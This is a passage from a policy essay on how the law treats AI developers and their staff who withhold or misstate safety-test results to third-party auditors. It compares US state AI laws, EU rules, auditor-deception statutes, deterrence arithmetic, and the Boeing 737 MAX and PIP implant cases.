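| Refusal | The auditor asked for the log and the developer wouldn't hand it over. | The developer, and any officer who ordered the refusal |
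| Delay | The developer produced the log after the auditor had signed. | The developer |
| Omission | An executive knew that the log mattered and kept quiet. | The executive and the developer |
| False statement | The head of research told the auditor that no such test existed, knowing that it did. | The head of research and the developer |
| Honest ignorance | Nobody who dealt with the auditor had heard of the test. | The developer, if reasonable enquiries would have found it |
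| Failure to ask | The auditor saw the contractor's invoice and didn't follow it up. | The auditor, and anyone at the developer who knowingly kept quiet |

A refusal to disclose is usually less harmful than an omission or a lie, because the auditor knows about it and can warn readers. It may also be justified, for example if the document is privileged legal advice. An auditor who doesn't know about an omission or a lie can't report it, so the law should treat both more severely than a refusal.

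Honest ignorance is harder to judge. Punishing a head of safety for not knowing about another team's experiment would achieve little. But if ignorance were always an excuse, a company would be safest knowing little, so it should be held responsible for failing to make reasonable enquiries. If it made them and still missed the log, probably nobody should be penalised. Once someone in charge learns of the log, though, they should have to correct the record, and staying silent would count as an omission.

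A supplier can also be at fault. If the contractor had reported 28% instead of 58%, and the developer had passed the false figure to the auditor in good faith, the contractor should compensate the developer under their contract. The developer should still answer to the state if it never checked the contractor's work.

The auditor's share of the blame shouldn't reduce the company's. If it did, a company with something to hide would benefit from hiring an auditor who asks few questions.

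### Whether Illinois penalizes withholding

Under the Illinois General Assembly's enacted text, a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. It applies if the developer:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the Act requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework;
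- fails to have a third party perform an independent audit "as required by subsection (d)";
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The ban on false statements should cover lying to the auditor about the framework, but its good-faith exception will excuse most honest ignorance. Withholding the log isn't on the list, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the audit clause covers it.

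A developer would point out that the legislature wrote a duty to give the auditor access and then left it out of a fairly detailed list of violations. Courts often read penalty clauses narrowly. A developer that hired a competent auditor, paid it and published its report has had a third party perform an audit, in the ordinary sense of those words. Under the access clause, the auditor "shall be granted" access, but the clause doesn't name the party that must grant it.

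The Attorney General would reply that the access clause is paragraph (1) of subsection (d), so an audit without that access isn't the audit that subsection (d) requires. On the developer's reading, a company could hire an auditor, deny it all access and owe nothing, which the legislature can hardly have intended.

The Attorney General's reading seems stronger when a developer withholds most of its records, because what remains is barely an audit. It is much weaker when a single log is missing, because a court could reasonably find that the audit took place with a gap in it. Most disputes will probably look more like the second case.

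The Attorney General could also act if the developer falsely told the auditor that it had handed over every relevant test, or if it broke a promise in its framework to cooperate with auditors. The auditor can report an unjustified refusal of access as a deviation in its own right, because the audit covers all of section 10, including the access clause. Such a report would embarrass the developer but would not carry a fine by itself. The simplest solution would be for the legislature to add "or fails to provide the access required by subsection (d)" to the list of violations that carry a fine.

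Delay is an even larger gap, because the Act sets no deadline for providing access or finishing the audit, and the developer's 30 days to publish start only when it receives the report. A developer that stalls its auditor therefore postpones publication. The Act's only daily penalty is for registration paperwork. A developer owes $1,000 for each day it fails to file its yearly disclosure statement or to correct false information in it.

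None of these penalties applies to an officer, a supplier or the auditor.

### California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 has nearly the same list but leaves out the audit. A Californian developer that hides a result from an outside evaluator therefore breaks SB 53 only if it also makes a misleading statement, violates its own framework or fails to make a required report. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, with no increase for repeat offenders.

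New York's RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones until an amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million, the same amounts as in Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Earlier drafts required a third-party audit, but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. A developer could use this to blame a supplier, or an auditor it had hired voluntarily.

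Under Article 99(5) of the EU's AI Act, anyone who gives "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" to a notified body or national authority in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and some mid-sized companies). This would cover a developer that was asked for five test logs and handed over four. But the rule applies only to replies, so a company that kept quiet about something nobody had asked for wouldn't breach it.

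Article 99 also allows notified bodies to be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching certain duties of their own. An amendment extended the same maximum to companies in a supply chain that fail to share required information with the provider of a high-risk system. Authorities setting a fine must consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, what it gained, how far it cooperated, and whether it reported the breach itself. The last factor matters a great deal for audits because it gives a company that discovers a missing log a reason to admit it.

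Developers of general-purpose models come under Article 101 instead. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from them, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A developer can be fined for failing to answer an information request, or for answering it incompletely or misleadingly, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* This rule covers only answers to the Commission, so a developer that misled an outside evaluator could be fined under it only if it also gave the Commission the same misleading account.

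The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the strictest of these laws towards companies that obstruct auditors. A very large platform must cooperate with its auditor, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaching that duty. The maximum fine for misleading the Commission itself is lower, at 1%, under the DSA's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. The Commission can also impose the lower fine on other people and organizations it has questioned, including the platform's auditors. The DSA's *Article 52* sets the same 6% maximum for breaches that national regulators handle.

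Under Article 76 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission can also charge a platform up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to supply information the Commission has formally ordered. For a company with an average daily turnover of $185 million, that is up to about $9 million a day. An auditor can't impose this penalty but could ask the Commission to.

### The fine on X

The Commission has used the DSA against a company that kept outsiders from its data, though they were researchers, not auditors. On December 5, 2025, it fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that X's terms barred researchers from collecting public data independently and that its formal procedures for granting access made it harder to get. The fine also covered X's paid blue checkmarks,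 which deceived users, and its advertisement register, which was unreliable and hard to search.

The investigation took two years. X and its owner, Elon Musk, are asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. In September 2026 the US government applied to support them, and the Commission said it would defend its decision (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

The lawsuit could also settle how far responsibility extends beyond the company that runs a service to those who own or control it. The Commission imposed the fine "jointly and severally," so it can collect the full amount from any liable party. The Commission referred to the turnover of the whole group of companies Musk controls, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The department objects that this ignores the legal separation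 between a company and its shareholders and involves American businesses that had nothing to do with X.

An owner shouldn't have to pay for a decision they knew nothing about. But if a percentage fine were based only on the operating company's turnover, a group could keep the fine very small by running a risky service through a subsidiary with almost no revenue.

### Personal liability for misleading an auditor

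Company law is stricter with individuals. Under section 501 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, a person who knowingly or recklessly makes a materially misleading statement to the company's auditor can go to prison for up to two years. The offence covers answers the auditor was entitled to require from junior staff as well as directors. Because recklessness is enough, it can cover a manager who assured the auditor that there were no other tests without caring whether that was true.

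Section 501 also makes it an offence to answer the auditor late, unless a prompt answer wasn't reasonably practicable. The maximum penalty is a fine of £1,000, so a manager facing an awkward question has a strong reason to stall rather than lie.

In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 13b2-2 forbids directors and officers of companies with registered securities to mislead the auditor of their accounts. This includes making statements that are misleading because they omit a material fact. The rule also bars officers, and anyone acting under their direction, from manipulating or coercing the auditor. The SEC can seek civil penalties and a ban on serving as an officer, and a wilful breach is a crime.

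A similar rule for AI audits would make the answer in the running example hard to defend if the person giving it knew about the contractor's test. It was true that the model hadn't reached the threshold "in any of those tests", but the answer left out the 58%. Neither section 501 nor Rule 13b2-2 applies to an audit of an AI safety framework, so a head of research at an Illinois developer could give the same answer without personally risking a penalty under the Act.

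Wilful deception is hard to prove. In *United States v. Goyal* (2010), a federal appeals court overturned the convictions of a software company's former finance chief, including several for lying to auditors, because prosecutors hadn't shown that he deceived them wilfully. It would be even harder to prove what a researcher believed about the relevance of an unusual test, since AI has no equivalent of established accounting rules.

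Personal liability could also make audits worse. Staff who fear prison may send every question to a lawyer, and an auditor learns much less from a lawyer's letter than from a conversation with an engineer. A reasonable compromise would be a civil penalty for people who knowingly or recklessly mislead the auditor, with an exemption for anyone who corrects a mistake promptly. Criminal penalties could apply only to forging or destroying records.

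The main penalties compare as follows.

| Rule | Conduct most relevant to audits | Maximum penalty | Who can owe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | False statements; no audit as required | $1 million, then $3 million | Large developers |
| SB 53 | False statements | $1 million per violation | Large developers |
| RAISE Act | False statements | $1 million, then $3 million | Large developers |
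| AI Act, Article 99(5) | Bad answers to notified bodies or national authorities | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | Whoever supplies the information |
| AI Act, Article 101 | Bad answers, or none, to the Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Developers of general-purpose models |
| DSA, Article 74 | Failing to cooperate with the auditor | 6% of turnover | Very large platforms and search engines |
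| Companies Act, section 501 | Misleading the auditor; answering late | Two years in prison; a £1,000 fine | Individuals |
| SEC Rule 13b2-2 | Misleading or pressuring the auditor | Civil penalties and bans; prison if wilful | Directors, officers and people they direct |

### When hiding pays

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people weigh the gain from an offence against the expected punishment. Applied to a developer that cares only about money, hiding a result pays if

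G > p × (F + L)

where G is the gain from hiding it, p is the chance that someone discovers and proves it, F is the fine, and L is everything else the developer would lose, such as customers and lawsuits.

Anthropic's revenue gives a sense of scale. It was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing, or about $128,000 a minute. A $1 million fine is therefore about eight minutes of sales, and a $3 million fine about 23 minutes. If a court found ten separate violations and fined a company of that size the maximum for each, the total would be $28 million, which is less than four hours of sales. A fine of 1% of annual turnover equals more than three and a half days of sales at any company. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace it would be about $680 million. (The comparison is only about size and doesn't imply that Anthropic hid anything.)

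Suppose a developer of that size would gain $200 million by hiding the 58% result and releasing its model a month earlier, without extra safeguards. If the truth came out, the developer would pay the fine and lose another $500 million in business and lawsuits.

| Fine | Chance of detection | Expected loss | Does hiding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | $100 million | Yes |
| $680 million | 20% | $236 million | No |
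| $1 million | 50% | About $250 million | No |
| $680 million | 5% | $59 million | Yes |

With a $1 million fine, concealment is profitable unless the chance of detection is at least 39.9%. Tripling the fine lowers that threshold only to 39.8%, so the Illinois penalty has almost no effect in this example, and any deterrence comes from the other losses. A fine of 1% of turnover lowers the threshold to about 17%. Even that fine fails when detection is unlikely, so lawmakers who raise fines should also give auditors the access they need to detect concealment.

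The gain and the other losses are invented, and real companies don't decide by calculation alone. Many people at AI developers would refuse to hide a dangerous result, however much they stood to gain. The calculation also assumes that whoever gets the gain also bears the loss. The best argument for some personal liability is that a manager can gain from hiding a result even when the company loses by it. The manager may get a bonus for an on-time release and work elsewhere by the time the company pays the fine.

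Very large fines may also lead a company that discovers an old omission to keep it hidden, if admitting it costs as much as getting caught. A substantial discount for companies that come forward would help, provided it shrinks once the auditor starts asking.

### Boeing and the flight-control software

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how hard it can be to decide who in a company is responsible. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down automatically. Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at high speed and later extended it to low speeds. It didn't disclose the change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decided how much training pilots needed. That group removed MCAS from its report on training, so airlines' manuals didn't mention it. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

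Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft, had dealt with the FAA group. In November 2016, he noticed in a simulator how MCAS behaved at low speed and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." If he had not known, his earlier statements were honest mistakes. Prosecutors charged him with fraud for failing to correct them. His lawyers argued that engineers had kept him uninformed and that Boeing had made him a scapegoat. In March 2022, a jury deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted him on all counts.

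Boeing itself had settled in January 2021. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, which matched prosecutors' estimate of what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. A fine equal to the gain deters a company only if it is certain to get caught. Boeing's other losses from the crashes and the grounding of the aircraft were roughly $20 billion, a far stronger deterrent, but Boeing incurred them only after two crashes.

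In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the settlement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the department made a new agreement with Boeing worth about $1.1 billion and asked the court to drop the charge. The judge did so that November but said he didn't think dismissing it served the public interest.

The company paid, but the only employee tried, Forkner, was acquitted, and no senior executive faced criminal charges over what Boeing told the FAA. The former chief executive paid $1 million to settle a civil case about misleading investors. The acquittal may well have been right. If the engineers didn't tell Forkner about the change until late, the main failure was that nobody at Boeing was responsible for making sure the FAA knew. A signed statement from each department head would at least have identified someone responsible.

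The FAA shared the blame because it was responsible for checking Boeing's work. A congressional investigation in 2020 criticized the agency for weak oversight and for delegating much of its work to Boeing's own employees. But the group that set the training requirements had never heard of the change, so it could hardly have asked about it. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. This duty to volunteer information puts the main burden on the company that has it.

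### PIP and its certifier

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland, for years. PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but staff hid the silicone and related paperwork before inspections. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported ruptures, and PIP collapsed. By then, probably more than 300,000 women around the world had its implants. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

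PIP had no money left to compensate its victims, so many of them sued TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that TÜV would have discovered that PIP wasn't using the approved gel if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the products or examine a manufacturer's business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the necessary steps to find out. The court left it to national law to decide whether patients could claim damages. Schmitt lost her case in Germany that June.

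A French commercial court in Toulon ruled against TÜV in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV maintained throughout that it was itself a victim of PIP's fraud.

TÜV was probably a victim, but it may still have been careless. An English judge wrote in 1896 that an auditor "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound," meaning that it may assume a company is honest until something looks wrong. The EU court's rule is similar, and it works well for the running example. An auditor that never had access to payment records shouldn't be held liable for missing the contractor, but one that saw an invoice for biology tests, found no matching report and did nothing should be held liable.

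A weakness of this rule is that an auditor that looks at little will see few warning signs, so professional standards also need to set the ordinary checks it must make. The EU did this for medical devices after PIP by requiring certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. For a frontier developer, comparing the payments to testing contractors with the list of tests seems a reasonable minimum. This is inexpensive and resembles the check that Schmitt argued TÜV should have made.

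PIP also shows that victims pursue auditors because the auditor may be the only solvent party left. That is hard on an auditor that was 10% to blame but has to pay for all the damage. A catastrophe involving AI could cost more than any audit firm is worth. If auditors face unlimited liability, some will leave an already small market, and others will fill their reports with disclaimers, as some DSA auditors already do. Germany caps what auditors of company accounts owe for ordinary negligence. A similar cap for AI audits seems sensible, as long as it doesn't cover auditors who knew of a problem or deliberately ignored one.

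The Illinois Act creates no penalty for a careless auditor, so an injured person would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, which often limits claims by people who weren't the auditor's clients. A developer that lied will also struggle to recover its losses from the auditor. In *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), New York's highest court reaffirmed that a company generally can't sue its auditor over a fraud by the company's own managers. In California, an auditor could lose the state's optional designation under SB 813. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy, the state's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must account for material misrepresentations in audit reports and failure to keep adequate documentation.

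### What a clean audit is worth in court

Suppose someone injured in an attack sues the developer for negligence, arguing that its model helped the attacker, and the developer produces a favourable audit report. SB 813 provides that an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case. A jury can therefore count the audit as evidence of care and still find the developer negligent. SB 813 also doesn't make a company liable solely because it failed to meet one of those standards.

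SB 813's treatment of AI audits is close to the ordinary American rule. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although most of their competitors didn't have them either. The court reasoned that following common practice is evidence of care, but that a whole industry can be careless. A court would probably accept an AI audit as evidence of care even without SB 813.

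LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier draft that would have given developers more protection, through a legal presumption of reasonable care for certified models. Plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption's effect would have depended on how much evidence they needed to overcome it. At the least, it would have given developers a better chance of ending a case before trial. Critics of that draft worried that the certifying bodies might become too close to the industry.

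The case for stronger protection starts with audits being voluntary under SB 813. A developer that hires an auditor pays for the audit and creates a written record of its weaknesses, which an injured person's lawyers can later demand. If it gets little in return, a careful developer may reasonably decide against an audit. Protection would also make the law more predictable, because juries judge a decision after seeing how badly it turned out. Without protection, a developer that met the best available standard could lose a lawsuit over a danger nobody had foreseen.

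There are several arguments against it:

- An auditor sees what the developer shows it, while an injured person's lawyers can demand documents under a court order. Protection would give the less informed judgment more weight.
- Developers would look for the auditor most likely to pass them, because a certificate would be worth a fortune in court.
- There is no agreed method for testing dangerous capabilities, so a court would be deferring to standards that may be wrong.
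- A model can change within weeks of an audit, and the protection might outlast the facts.
- The cost of mistakes would move from developers to people who never agreed to take the risk.

The first argument is the strongest for this subject because unconditional protection would reward concealment. A developer that hid the contractor's log would receive a better audit report than one that disclosed it.

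Michigan tried to deal with this problem for medicines. A 1995 law protected drug makers from most lawsuits if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug, unless the company had knowingly withheld information from the agency. But in *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst* (2004), a federal appeals court held that patients could use this exception only if the federal government itself had found that the company committed fraud. The exception was sensible, but the ruling left patients with almost no way to prove that it applied. Michigan repealed the protection in 2023.

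California's rule therefore seems right while the methods are immature. If lawmakers later want to encourage voluntary audits with a presumption of care, they could limit it to the model version and risks that the auditor examined. They could also require senior managers to certify that they gave the auditor everything material. An injured person should be able to defeat the presumption by proving in the same lawsuit that the developer withheld something important, without waiting for a regulator to act. These terms would give the developer a reason to show the auditor the contractor's log instead of leaving it in a research folder.
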